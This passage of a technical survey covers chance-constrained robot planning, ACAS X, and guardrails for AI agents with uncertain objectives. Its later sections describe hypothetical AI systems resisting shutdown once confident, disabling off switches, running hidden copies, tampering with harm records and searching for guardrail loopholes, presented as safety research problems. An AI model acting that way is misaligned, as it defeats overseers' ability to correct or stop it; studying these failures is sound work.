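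The evidence for the 85% figure is weaker. With three failures in 30 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 24%. To confirm a rate below 15%, the trial would have needed 50 rooms with only three failures. Still, Dixit and colleagues calibrated the margin in simulation and then tested it with real chairs and a real camera, so the test could have revealed a mistake in the model. The method assumes that nothing in the room moves.

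### Robot arms and ground vehicles

In *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a UR5e robot arm tied together two steel bars that a worker was holding. The worker's arms sagged with fatigue, and the weight of the tying tool changed as it used up wire. A neural network predicted the distribution of the robot's next positions. The planner represented the worker's arms as ellipsoids with uncertain centres and worked under a 10% limit on the probability of collision.

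The check on each movement uses only the mean and variance of a function that is negative inside an obstacle. The mean must be at least √(0.9/0.1) = 3 standard deviations above zero. The robot at the drop would need the same margin to guarantee a 10% limit whatever the distribution, compared with 1.28 standard deviations for a Gaussian.

In tests before the physical trial, the arm succeeded in nine of ten attempts at each of three noise levels. The failures came from the tool missing the bars, so the 90% success rate does not confirm the 10% limit on collisions. On the real arm, Meng and colleagues show one successful run and report that a planner without the learned model failed to reach the target. Their planner checked for collisions only between the tying tool and the worker's arms, and it used a scan made beforehand, so its belief would have been wrong if the worker had stepped forward.

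A robot arm can often stop safely when its planner finds no acceptable movement. In *CSymPlan* (2026), a Franka arm completed 27 of 30 physical tasks and stopped in the other three, including once in a narrow passage through a maze. There were no safety violations, but with only 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true violation rate is 9.5%.

The evidence from ground vehicles is more limited. *ColNav* (2026) tested a small wheeled vehicle that had to drive 4.25 m past a fixed obstacle and another moving at 0.8 m/s. A tracking filter estimated where the moving obstacle was, and the planner chose among 35 possible paths about three times a second. The paper reports average clearances and times from five trials with each of two versions of the method. The more conservative version came closer to an obstacle because it avoided the moving one early by taking a longer route around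 the fixed one. Clearance is therefore a poor substitute for the probability of collision, since a small gap beside a stationary object may be safer than a larger gap beside a moving one.

### ACAS X

The collision avoidance system ACAS X has come much closer to everyday use than any of these robots. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed its logic for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It succeeds a system that uses hand-written rules to tell airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Aviation standards bodies published a standard for the airliner version in 2018.

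Its designers modelled an encounter as a POMDP. The state includes the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally, and the advice the pilot has already received. The other aircraft may accelerate at random, and the pilot may be slow to respond. A computer works backwards through the model in advance and stores the expected cost of each piece of advice in each state.

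In flight, the tracker produces a belief made up of several possible states, each with a weight. The system looks up the cost of each piece of advice in each state, averages these costs using the weights, and chooses the advice with the lowest average. This method accounts for current uncertainty but assumes that the exact state will be known one step later. The system therefore never gives advice just to learn more about the other aircraft.

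The design uses penalties and sets no limit on the probability of failure. A near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has by far the largest penalty. Alerts and reversals of earlier advice have smaller ones. The designers simulated many encounters, compared the rates of near collisions and unnecessary alerts, adjusted the penalties, and repeated the process.

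Suppose the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.001 for an alert. The system then alerts the pilot whenever doing so would cut the probability of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 0.5% without an alert and 0.01% with one, the system gives the alert. A planner that had to minimise alerts under a 1% limit would not, because 0.5% is within the limit. If the risk is 40% whatever the pilot does, no option meets the 1% limit, but the system can still use the penalties to choose the best one.

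The safety assessment relied mainly on simulation. Engineers used radar recordings of real air traffic to build statistical models of encounters, simulated very large numbers of encounters, and compared the rate of near collisions with and without the system. The FAA began flight tests with staged encounters in 2013, and NASA tested a version for uncrewed aircraft in 2014. Such flights can reveal problems with the sensors, the tracker or the pilots' responses, but there are far too few to measure the rate of near collisions. Confirming that the rate is below even one in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 staged encounters without a near collision.

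ACAS X shows that a planner can do without a chance constraint if its designers can measure the risk and adjust the penalties until the risk is acceptable. This was practical because aircraft encounters are all much alike and radar had recorded many of them. The measured risk is an average over that traffic, and the same penalties could give a different risk in other traffic. A robot that faces a new task every day has no such record, so stating the limit on risk directly is more useful. But the robot's designers would still have to test whether the computed risk was right, as the designers of ACAS X did.

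### Requested and observed risk

The table compares the limits with the results of the physical trials. The last column gives the highest true failure rate per trial compatible with the results at 95% confidence.

| Trial | Requested limit | Failures | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones swapping places, at each noise level | 3% per step | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| Crazyflie among obstacles | 10% at each moment | 0 of 15 | 18% |
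| Walking robot among chairs | 15% per room | 3 of 30 | 24% |

Only the trial with the walking robot measured failures over the same unit as its limit on the probability of failure. A limit for each step or moment doesn't determine how often a whole run may fail, so a low failure rate per run can't show whether the planner's probabilities were right.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) write in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* that nobody has systematically compared predicted and actual collision rates for planners that keep replanning. They add that several studies, including the two-drone study, found far fewer collisions than the limit allowed.

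In simulation, Serfling and colleagues compared a planner's predicted risk of collision at the next step with whether the robot was then within 0.8 m of someone, which counted as a collision. Hardware studies could make the same comparison. The simulated wheeled robot drove 36 m along a corridor among pedestrians, with at least 100 runs per setting and a 5% limit on the risk of collision at each step. They also deliberately made the robot's beliefs too narrow or too wide.

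With narrow beliefs in the densest crowd, the planner predicted an average risk of 0.09%, but the robot was in collision 4.8% of the time. The planner underestimated the risk in all 12 combinations of crowd and belief, even when the beliefs were meant to be too wide. The gap was smallest when the planner predicted 0.32% and the observed rate was 0.88%.

The predictions were also bad at identifying dangerous moments. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. In the densest crowd with narrow beliefs, the planner scored 0.047, hardly better than the score of about 0.048 it would have got by always predicting zero risk.

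With ordinary beliefs, the robot was in collision 4.2% of the time in the densest crowd. This is within the 5% limit, but it adds up to about two seconds of each 48-second trip.

Wider beliefs did not reliably help. When the beliefs about pedestrians were already too wide, making the robot's belief about its own position too wide as well cut the share of successful trips from 95% to 67%. The robot drove faster and its predicted risk halved. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, as in satellite warnings. But they widened the belief by changing a setting in the robot's localisation filter, which may also have made its position estimates worse.

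Very strict limits are impractical to test directly. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) aims for less than one dangerous failure per million hours when a robot works beside a person. Confirming that on hardware would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years with one robot. The study instead combined recorded human movements with 265 billion random placements on a computer. The only version that missed the target took its margins from a Gaussian distribution. This kind of estimate can support a very strict limit, but only for people who move like those in the recordings.

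### Dangers missing from the belief

A planner can't calculate the risk from an obstacle it doesn't know about. *MoMa-NMP* (2026) describes physical trials in which two standard planners for robot arms built a map of obstacles from a single view. The map left out the parts hidden from the camera, so planned movements could pass through them.

Replanning during the movement made collisions more frequent. Before each new plan, the software had to delete points close to the robot to avoid treating the robot's body as an obstacle, and this also removed parts of real obstacles nearby. Neither planner had a chance constraint, but a constraint calculated from the same map would have treated the missing parts as empty space.

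Predictions of movement can fail in a similar way. In a simulation by Zhu and Alonso-Mora, six drones swapped places while each assumed that the others would fly at constant velocity. Two came within 0.56 m of each other, which counts as a collision. Zhu and Alonso-Mora suggest a stricter limit for such cases. But the predictions were systematically wrong because the drones were turning to avoid each other, and the problem disappeared when they shared their plans.

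Designers sometimes knowingly give up a guarantee to keep the robot moving. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses regions that should contain each pedestrian's next position 90% of the time. The software shrinks these regions to a size the robot can navigate around, and the paper acknowledges that the 90% rate is then no longer guaranteed, especially when people move in unfamiliar ways. The method ran on a real wheeled robot, but the demonstration did not test how often the regions contained pedestrians' next positions.

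On the walking robot, Dixit and colleagues used a more direct remedy for hidden obstacles. The robot's map has a third category, "unknown", for places the camera hasn't seen, and the planner may use only space identified as free. The robot may have to take a longer route or look around first, but the planner doesn't need an estimate of the probability that something is hidden behind a chair.

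## Theory for agents with uncertain objectives

The robots and drones in those trials were uncertain about positions and movements, but their designers had already decided what counted as a failure. An agent that follows instructions may not know what counts as one. The household robot clearing a desk can see the loose papers, but it doesn't know whether their owner wants to keep them. The hidden variable in such cases is the intended reward function, or the meaning of "harm".

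### A limit on the chance of a bad result

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it, and uses that evidence to derive a reward posterior, or belief over reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice, an engineer, has grass and dirt paths in mind when she writes a function that rewards her robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered.

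They assume that a designer tends to write functions that work well in the training environment:

P(written function | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the written function produces in training)

Here β describes how good the designer is at this task. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards. Because the training environment has no lava, the true reward for crossing lava has no effect on the formula. Alice's function therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava.

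Suppose a detour is worth 8 units. A shortcut across the lava is worth 10 + w, where w is the unknown reward for crossing lava, and the robot's belief about w is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. A chance constraint over the reward posterior requires

P( V(π, θ) < y ) ≤ Δ

where V(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π if θ is the true reward function, and y is the lowest acceptable value. With y = 0, the shortcut has a 2.3% chance of being unacceptable, so a 1% limit forbids it and the robot takes the detour.

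Under the *percentile criterion*, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010, the designer instead fixes the permitted probability and looks for the policy with the highest y. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), this y is a high-confidence lower bound on the policy's performance. At a permitted probability of 1%, the shortcut's bound is 10 − 2.326 × 5, or −1.6, while the detour's is 8. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions, but efficient methods exist when the rewards are Gaussian. A policy's total reward is then a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities, so the margin rule for the robot at the drop also applies here.

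An agent that maximises expected reward over the same posterior takes the shortcut, because 10 is more than 8. It would do so even if the standard deviation were 50. The reason is that averages can be taken in either order:

Σ_θ P(θ) × V(π, θ) = expected total of R̄ under π, where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ) R_θ(s, a)

A policy's average value over all the reward functions in the posterior equals its value under the mean reward function. Planning with the whole posterior therefore gives the same policy as planning with the mean as a point estimate, so uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make the agent more cautious.

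### Why an uncertain agent might ask first

The two sides are equal only if the agent learns nothing more about the reward before it acts. Suppose the household robot is still 97% sure that the owner wants the papers gone. It gains 1 unit for throwing them out if she does, loses 10 if she doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving them alone. Throwing them out without asking is worth 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67 on average. If the robot asks first and gets a correct answer, it never destroys anything she wants, and the average rises to 0.97. The robot should therefore ask unless asking lowers the reward by more than 0.30.

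*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. The action has a value U to the person, which the robot doesn't know. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0) over the robot's beliefs about U, which is at least as much as acting or switching off. A robot that isn't sure whether U is positive therefore has a reason to leave the switch working.

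This caution comes from the opportunity to get information. If the owner is away and the papers have to go today, an expected-reward maximiser throws them out despite a 3% risk of destroying something she wants. A 1% limit on that risk still forbids throwing them out.

Both the average and the percentile criterion require all the reward functions to share a scale. If the loss for destroying wanted papers were 100 instead of 10, throwing them out would be worth −2.03 on average, and observing the owner's choices under certainty could not show which number is right. Limiting the probability of a harmful event avoids part of this problem, because it requires only the event's probability under each hypothesis.

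### Bounding the harm under the true theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a guardrail can block harmful actions when the true probability of harm is unknown. Each hypothesis, or *theory*, predicts the agent's observations and gives a probability that an action will cause harm. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. Averaging the harm probability over the posterior can understate the danger if the true theory is one of a few that predict harm, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for an upper bound on the harm probability under the true theory.

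They start with data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the list of theories is countable, no two make identical predictions, and the true theory has a positive prior weight, then the posterior converges on the truth. After enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior of all. The guardrail then picks the theory with the largest value of

posterior × probability of harm

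This product is at least as large for the chosen theory as for the true theory, but the chosen theory's posterior is no larger. Its harm probability must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, so a guardrail cannot check whether the bound applies yet.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action affects what it sees next. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that one divided by the true theory's posterior does not rise on average, so it is unlikely ever to grow by a large factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the true theory's prior is 20%, its posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1%.

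The guardrail uses this to build a set of plausible theories. It ranks theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever. The highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to an action is then an upper bound on the true harm probability, for every action at every step.

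The table applies two cutoffs to three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | In the set at α = 0.05? | In the set at α = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.08 | 0.01 | Yes (needs 0.049) | Yes |
| C | 0.02 | 0.5 | No (needs 0.05) | Yes (needs 0.01) |
| Highest harm in the set | | | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm is 0.0009 + 0.0008 + 0.0100 = 0.0117. Under a 2% limit, the average and the 0.05 cutoff would both allow the action, while the 0.01 cutoff would block it. The rule for independent data would also block it, because theory C has the largest product. Taking a maximum is not always more cautious than averaging. At a cutoff of 0.05, the worst case in the set is 1%, which is lower than the average of 1.17% because the set leaves out theory C.

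The right cutoff depends on the true theory's prior weight, which nobody knows. If that weight is 20%, a cutoff just below 0.01 gives 95% confidence, but one just below 0.05 gives only 75%. If a designer starts with 1,000 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires a cutoff below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior probability of 0.0001 can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, and in their simulated test a very low cutoff blocked almost every action.

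The probability that the plausible set ever excludes the truth is at most δ, however many actions the agent takes, but the risk of harm that the guardrail permits for each action accumulates. With δ = 0.5% and a limit of 0.01% per action, the total risk over 50 actions is at most 0.5% + 50 × 0.01% = 1%.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes to build such a guardrail from a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and answers questions but pursues no goals in the world. Calculating an exact posterior over all theories is impossible, so a neural network learns to approximate their average prediction. Ordinary training can make a network overconfident. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training does not penalise the network for relying entirely on the other. The proposal uses training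 objectives that favour covering every plausible theory, which should make the network estimate a risk halfway between the two theories' predictions.

The guardrail checks another AI system's proposed output as follows:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "don't discard anything I might need".
2. It estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of them.
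3. It rejects the output if this probability is above a threshold.

Elsewhere, the proposal describes the risk as the expected probability of harm across all the interpretations, which can be very different. Suppose there is a 90% chance that "anything I might need" means only signed documents, and a 10% chance that it includes handwritten notes. Throwing out a page of notes then has a 10% expected probability of a violation, but a 100% probability of violating at least one plausible interpretation. A guardrail with a 20% threshold would allow the action under the first rule and block it under the second. The second, stricter rule also blocks more each time someone thinks of another plausible interpretation, so it needs a cutoff for plausibility, like α.

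Until such a system exists, the proposal is to adapt existing language models to estimate risk and give short explanations. The guardrail can also pass unclear cases to a person.

### Risk compared with abstaining

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more exact version. Their system answers questions with probabilities. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail asks the same predictor how likely a specified harmful event H is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the system abstains. It withholds the answer if

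ln(odds of H if released) − ln(odds of H if withheld) ≥ α

where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. (This α is a different quantity from the cutoff for plausible theories.)

With α = 0.69, the system withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm. It would withhold one that raised the risk from 0.001% to 0.003%, but release one that raised it from 10% to 15%. Unlike a chance constraint, this rule does not limit the total probability of harm. Its advantage is that the system can still answer when there are dangers outside its control. If the background risk were 5%, a 1% limit on the total risk would block every answer, including those that reduced the risk.

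The comparison assumes that abstaining is safe. The paper acknowledges that a different threshold is needed when abstaining carries its own risk, as it would for a collision warning.

Many small increases can add up, as they do for a robot that gets a fresh risk allowance each time it replans. If each answer raised the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases simply added, 1,000 answers would multiply the odds by about 22,000. A risk of one in a million would become 2.2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set another limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole deployment compared with always abstaining. They state that checking each answer does not guarantee that this limit is met. A designer could divide A_safe among a fixed number of answers, but that requires a proof of how the increases combine, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

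Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor which misjudges harm in a systematic way. They call a predictor dangerous if its deployment behind the guardrail would exceed A_safe. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most their product, one in a million.

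Nobody can calculate R or C in practice, so the case rests on arguments that both are small. The argument for a small R is that causing serious harm past the guardrail takes many false safety judgments that fit together, and few random predictors would make them. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it releases an answer, so nothing steers training towards those few predictors. The proof is only a few lines long, and whether the bound is useful depends almost entirely on C. If training always produced a dangerous predictor, C would be at least 1/R and the bound would be no help. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them would not prove it.

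The theorem also measures harm by the exact posterior rather than by actual outcomes. It does not cover deliberate misuse, adversarial questions or errors caused by poor data, and the safety argument separately assumes that the exact posterior would stay within A_safe. The 2024 bounds cover one of these gaps, the possibility that the exact posterior understates the true harm. But they assume that the guardrail can calculate this posterior, whereas the 2026 theorem applies to a trained network that only approximates it.

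### No agreed failure set

Engineers agree that driving over a drop is a failure, but people disagree about what counts as harm from an assistant that gives medical advice or edits news. A posterior can represent uncertainty about what one person meant, but it can't settle a disagreement between people. If 60% of the people affected consider an action harmful, that 60% is not a probability that more evidence would move towards 0 or 1.

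Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave the choice of H to people and concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. However, a failure set can be useful without containing everything bad. People with very different values could agree to forbid one of their examples, in which an AI system reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server.

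Another approach is to avoid defining harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a posterior over models of the world, including the rewards it will receive. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover more than a share β of the posterior, then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest. With the posteriors in the table above, β = 0.95 would include theories A and B, and β = 0.99 would also include C.

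With posterior probability above β, this policy's true value is at least the worst-case value, so the policy also provides the kind of bound that the percentile criterion uses. It may be more cautious than the criterion requires, because the agent chooses the models by their probability alone, without considering the policy.

A pessimistic agent avoids trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve under those models. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

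Their safety result covers any event E that has never happened, provided that a model in the agent's class can detect it. For the true model of the world, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can separate the two before E happens. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

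1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true model and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of w. If both are 1%, a guarantee of 99% requires β = 0.999999.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a good action and a worse one, the agent learns to choose the good one more than half the time.

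The agent needs no definition of harm, but it can't tell harmful unprecedented events from beneficial ones, such as the first cure for a disease. The mentor can still cause E, so the guarantee depends on the mentor's judgment. The performance results hold only as time goes to infinity, and the agent can be computed only with very simple models.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot reveal

A robot can reduce its position error by taking more measurements, but some questions about a person's objectives, as in the lava case, remain open however long the agent watches. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes more generally that an agent cannot infer both a person's reward function and how rational the person is from behaviour alone. If the owner throws out a letter, she may have wanted it gone or made a mistake. Someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted would behave exactly like a rational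 person with the opposite wishes.

An agent can apply a chance constraint without identifying the true reward. When the evidence cannot distinguish a harmless hypothesis from a harmful one, their relative probabilities stay the same and the limit on the probability of failure still applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues favour this kind of uncertainty. They argue that reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in training should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote, so a robot that never encountered lava in training should be wary of it.

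The drawback is that the answer then depends on the prior. If the standard deviation for lava were 4 instead of 5, the shortcut's chance of being unacceptable would fall from 2.3% to 0.6%, and the shortcut would meet the 1% limit. Nothing in Alice's training environment could show which figure is right. A designer can check a model of a robot's position sensor against measured errors, but cannot check a prior over rewards this way because no instrument measures the true reward.

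A harder case arises when the agent considers every reward function and its reverse plausible. Each action is then terrible under one of them, so the guardrail blocks everything. To avoid this, the designer has to assume that people usually act in their own interest, which behaviour alone cannot confirm.

Bengio and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar pair of theories. Under the first, the data show when harm has occurred, and under the second, when someone has *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so a low enough cutoff keeps both in the plausible set. If the first theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But once tampering has succeeded, the false records count as evidence for the second theory.

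### A truth outside the hypotheses

All the guarantees above require the true theory or model to have positive prior weight. If it has none, the posterior still sums to 1 and may assign one theory a probability near 1. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations, and these may be wrong about harm.

Suppose neither of two theories is exactly true. One gives a 0.1% chance of harm from an action, and the other gives the correct chance, 50%. If the first fits each ordinary observation 1% better, 1,000 observations favour it by about 21,000 to 1. The average risk is then about 0.1%, and even a cutoff of 0.01 removes the theory with the correct risk.

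*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines agents that learn a reward function from a person who knows it, an approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It shows that an agent with a wrong set of possible reward functions may ignore a command to shut down. The agent's posterior doesn't converge on the truth, so the agent can be confident that disobeying is better for the person when it is worse. Preventing this would require uncertainty about everything that could matter, and according to the paper, Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

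It is much easier to accept that an agent's hypotheses include the truth if the set of hypotheses is enormous. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every model that a computer program could in principle approximate. But a larger set requires more computation, and it gives each hypothesis a smaller prior weight, so the agent must be more cautious for the guarantees to hold.

An easier remedy is to reserve some probability for the case where none of the listed theories is right, much as the walking robot's map marked unseen places as unknown. If a designer reserves 2% and counts any unfamiliar action as harmful in that case, a 1% limit on the probability of harm blocks unfamiliar actions but can still allow actions with a long safe record. The designer has to choose the 2% by judgment and decide what counts as familiar. Even so, the reserve stops the agent from becoming completely confident in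 a list of theories that may all be wrong.

### Searching for errors in the risk estimate

An optimising agent in effect searches for mistakes in its model, whereas wind and sensor noise occur regardless of where a robot's model is wrong. The agent selects the plans with the best estimates, and some of those plans look good only because their estimates are wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls such plans "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality.

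Suppose a guardrail mistakenly approves one in 1,000 harmful plans. If an agent proposes one harmful plan, the chance of approval is 0.1%. If it proposes 1,000 and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 63%, and with 5,000 it is 99.3%. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence about the plans that an extensive search would find, and a more capable agent can search further.

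Part of the solution comes from robotics, where Natraj and colleagues set their margin from the largest error over several plans for each problem, so that it would hold whichever plan the planner chose. This method works here only if the test plans come from a search as thorough as the agent's. A designer can also limit the number of attempts. After ten harmful proposals, the chance of a mistaken approval is about 1%, so the system could stop the agent and call a person after a few rejections. This limit fails if the agent can predict the guardrail's decisions and search privately.

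In the Scientist AI proposal, the guardrail also rejects questions with nearly impossible premises, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has zero probability and unreliable when that probability is tiny. An agent might otherwise use such premises as loopholes. The proposal concedes that strong guarantees probably also require constraints on the agent's design. It suggests building the agent from the same cautious predictor, so that no separate system is trying to get past the guardrail.

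That is the best of these replies, because it reduces the search for loopholes instead of trying to withstand it. But nobody has proved a bound for it, and this objection has the weakest answer of the five. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list loopholes in the risk estimate as an open problem, and the 2026 theorem does not cover an outside agent that searches for them.

### When the belief becomes confident

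As an agent learns, the probability that it has misunderstood its objective falls, so a limit on that probability eventually stops restricting the agent. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes how agents that accept shutdown because they are uncertain can lose that reason as they learn.

In its example, an AI system starts with three equally likely utility functions. When it begins to pursue the first and sees its programmers approach the off switch, it concludes that the first function is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. Suppose a compromise between those two is worth 40 units, while the programmers, who know the right function, would achieve 60 without the AI. If those were the only options, the AI should let them switch it off. But it could also avoid shutdown, study the programmers until it knows the right function, and then pursue it. If that is worth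 90, the AI resists. Uncertainty that it can never resolve doesn't make it accept shutdown either, because the AI averages over it and acts on the mean utility function.

The off-switch result has related limits. *The Veto Variable* points out that it requires an agent with calibrated uncertainty and a person whose decisions are good evidence of what is best. The original off-switch paper also notes that the agent may prefer to disable the switch if it can get the same information elsewhere. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the agent must already be trying to serve the person's interests, which is an unsolved problem.

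Once the household robot is confident enough, it has no reason to ask. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. When the robot is 97% sure that she wants the papers gone, asking is worth 0.91 and acting 0.67, so it asks. When it is 99.9% sure, asking is worth 0.95 and acting 0.99, so it throws them out. A 1% limit on the probability of destroying something she wants now permits this, because the robot computes a risk of 0.1%.

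If the robot's confidence is justified, it should behave this way, since an assistant that asked about every scrap of paper would be useless. The objection therefore matters mainly when the agent is confident and wrong because its prior or its list of hypotheses was bad, which is exactly when people want an off switch. Arbital points out that, to let itself be stopped, the agent would have to believe that its own conclusions are worse than the programmers' judgment, even after taking their attempt to stop it into account. Ordinary updating does not produce this belief, because the agent treats the attempt as one more piece of evidence and then trusts its updated conclusion.

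A chance constraint can forbid an agent from disabling its off switch even when the agent is certain of its objective, which reward uncertainty alone cannot do. The designer can include disabling the switch in the failure set. The probability of that failure depends on what the agent does to the switch, not on what it believes about rewards. Any plan that disables the switch has a failure probability close to 100%, so it violates the constraint.

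Other similar proposals change the agent's goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* states that its method can alter any goal so that the agent accepts later changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utility functions is enough to make an agent accept correction in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. The paper counts the switch as working only if waiting for the person and receiving the answer "off" would lead to a shutdown.

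Defining the failure is still difficult. Arbital describes an AI system that keeps a hidden copy running while the original shuts down, so that the switch appears to work. If the failure set covers only the switch, it would not rule this out. The designer has to define what it means for the whole system to stop, and the guardrail has to detect ways the agent might get around that definition.

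## Experiments with agents that infer their objectives

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues tests its guardrails on a problem small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. The agent doesn't know which reward function is true, but it knows everything else. If the bounds were too loose or too strict to be useful here, they would be unlikely to do better in a harder setting.

### The exploding bandit

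A *bandit* is a machine with several arms, each of which gives a random reward when pulled. This one has ten arms, and the agent can pull one arm per step for up to 25 steps. Each arm has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see, but only features on a hidden list add to the reward. An arm's reward is the number of its features on the list, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. Because arms share features, each pull also provides evidence about the other arms.

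If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold, about 4.1, is the mean reward of the best arm, averaged over random bandits. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward, and a guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit C. If the guardrail forbids all ten arms, the episode ends.

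Bengio and colleagues compared four ways of estimating that chance. The table applies them to an arm with five features before the first pull.

| Guardrail | Estimated chance of an explosion |
|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 14% |
| Highest in the plausible set, with a very low cutoff α | 81% |
| Theory with the largest posterior × probability of harm | 81% |
| True list, included for comparison | Almost 0% to 81%, depending on how many features count |

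They ran 10,000 episodes and varied both C and α. When α was close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At the start of an episode, all 1,024 theories have the same posterior, so any α below 1/1,024 keeps them all in the set, including the theory that every feature counts. With C at 10%, the only arms that then pass are those with two features or fewer, about one arm in 18. In 57% of episodes, no arm would pass, so the episode would end before the agent could collect any evidence to show which arms were safe.

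When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Loosening the guardrail increased the agent's reward up to a point, but with C at 10%, the reward lost to early explosions eventually exceeded the reward gained from riskier choices.

With a high α, the guardrail also underestimates the risk of the most dangerous arms. Suppose four of an arm's six features count, so its true chance of exploding is about 45%. With α = 1, the guardrail starts with a single theory out of 1,024 equally likely ones. There is a 66% chance that three or fewer of the arm's features count under that theory, which makes the estimate at most 13%. An arm is usually dangerous because more of its features count than under a typical theory. Bengio and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation, where a high α usually gave estimates that were too low for actions with a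 true risk of 50% but high enough for less dangerous actions.

The theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing when the cutoff α is above about 0.001. At higher cutoffs, the share of estimates that were high enough was well above this bound. At middling cutoffs, the guardrail performed much like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear practical advantage for the plausible set.

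Even the guardrail given the true list often let the bandit explode when C was 10%. C limits the risk of each pull, and 25 pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the risk of an explosion over a full episode below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per pull.

The experiment leaves out the hardest problem, because the true theory is always one of the 1,024 that the agent considers.

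### Lavaland

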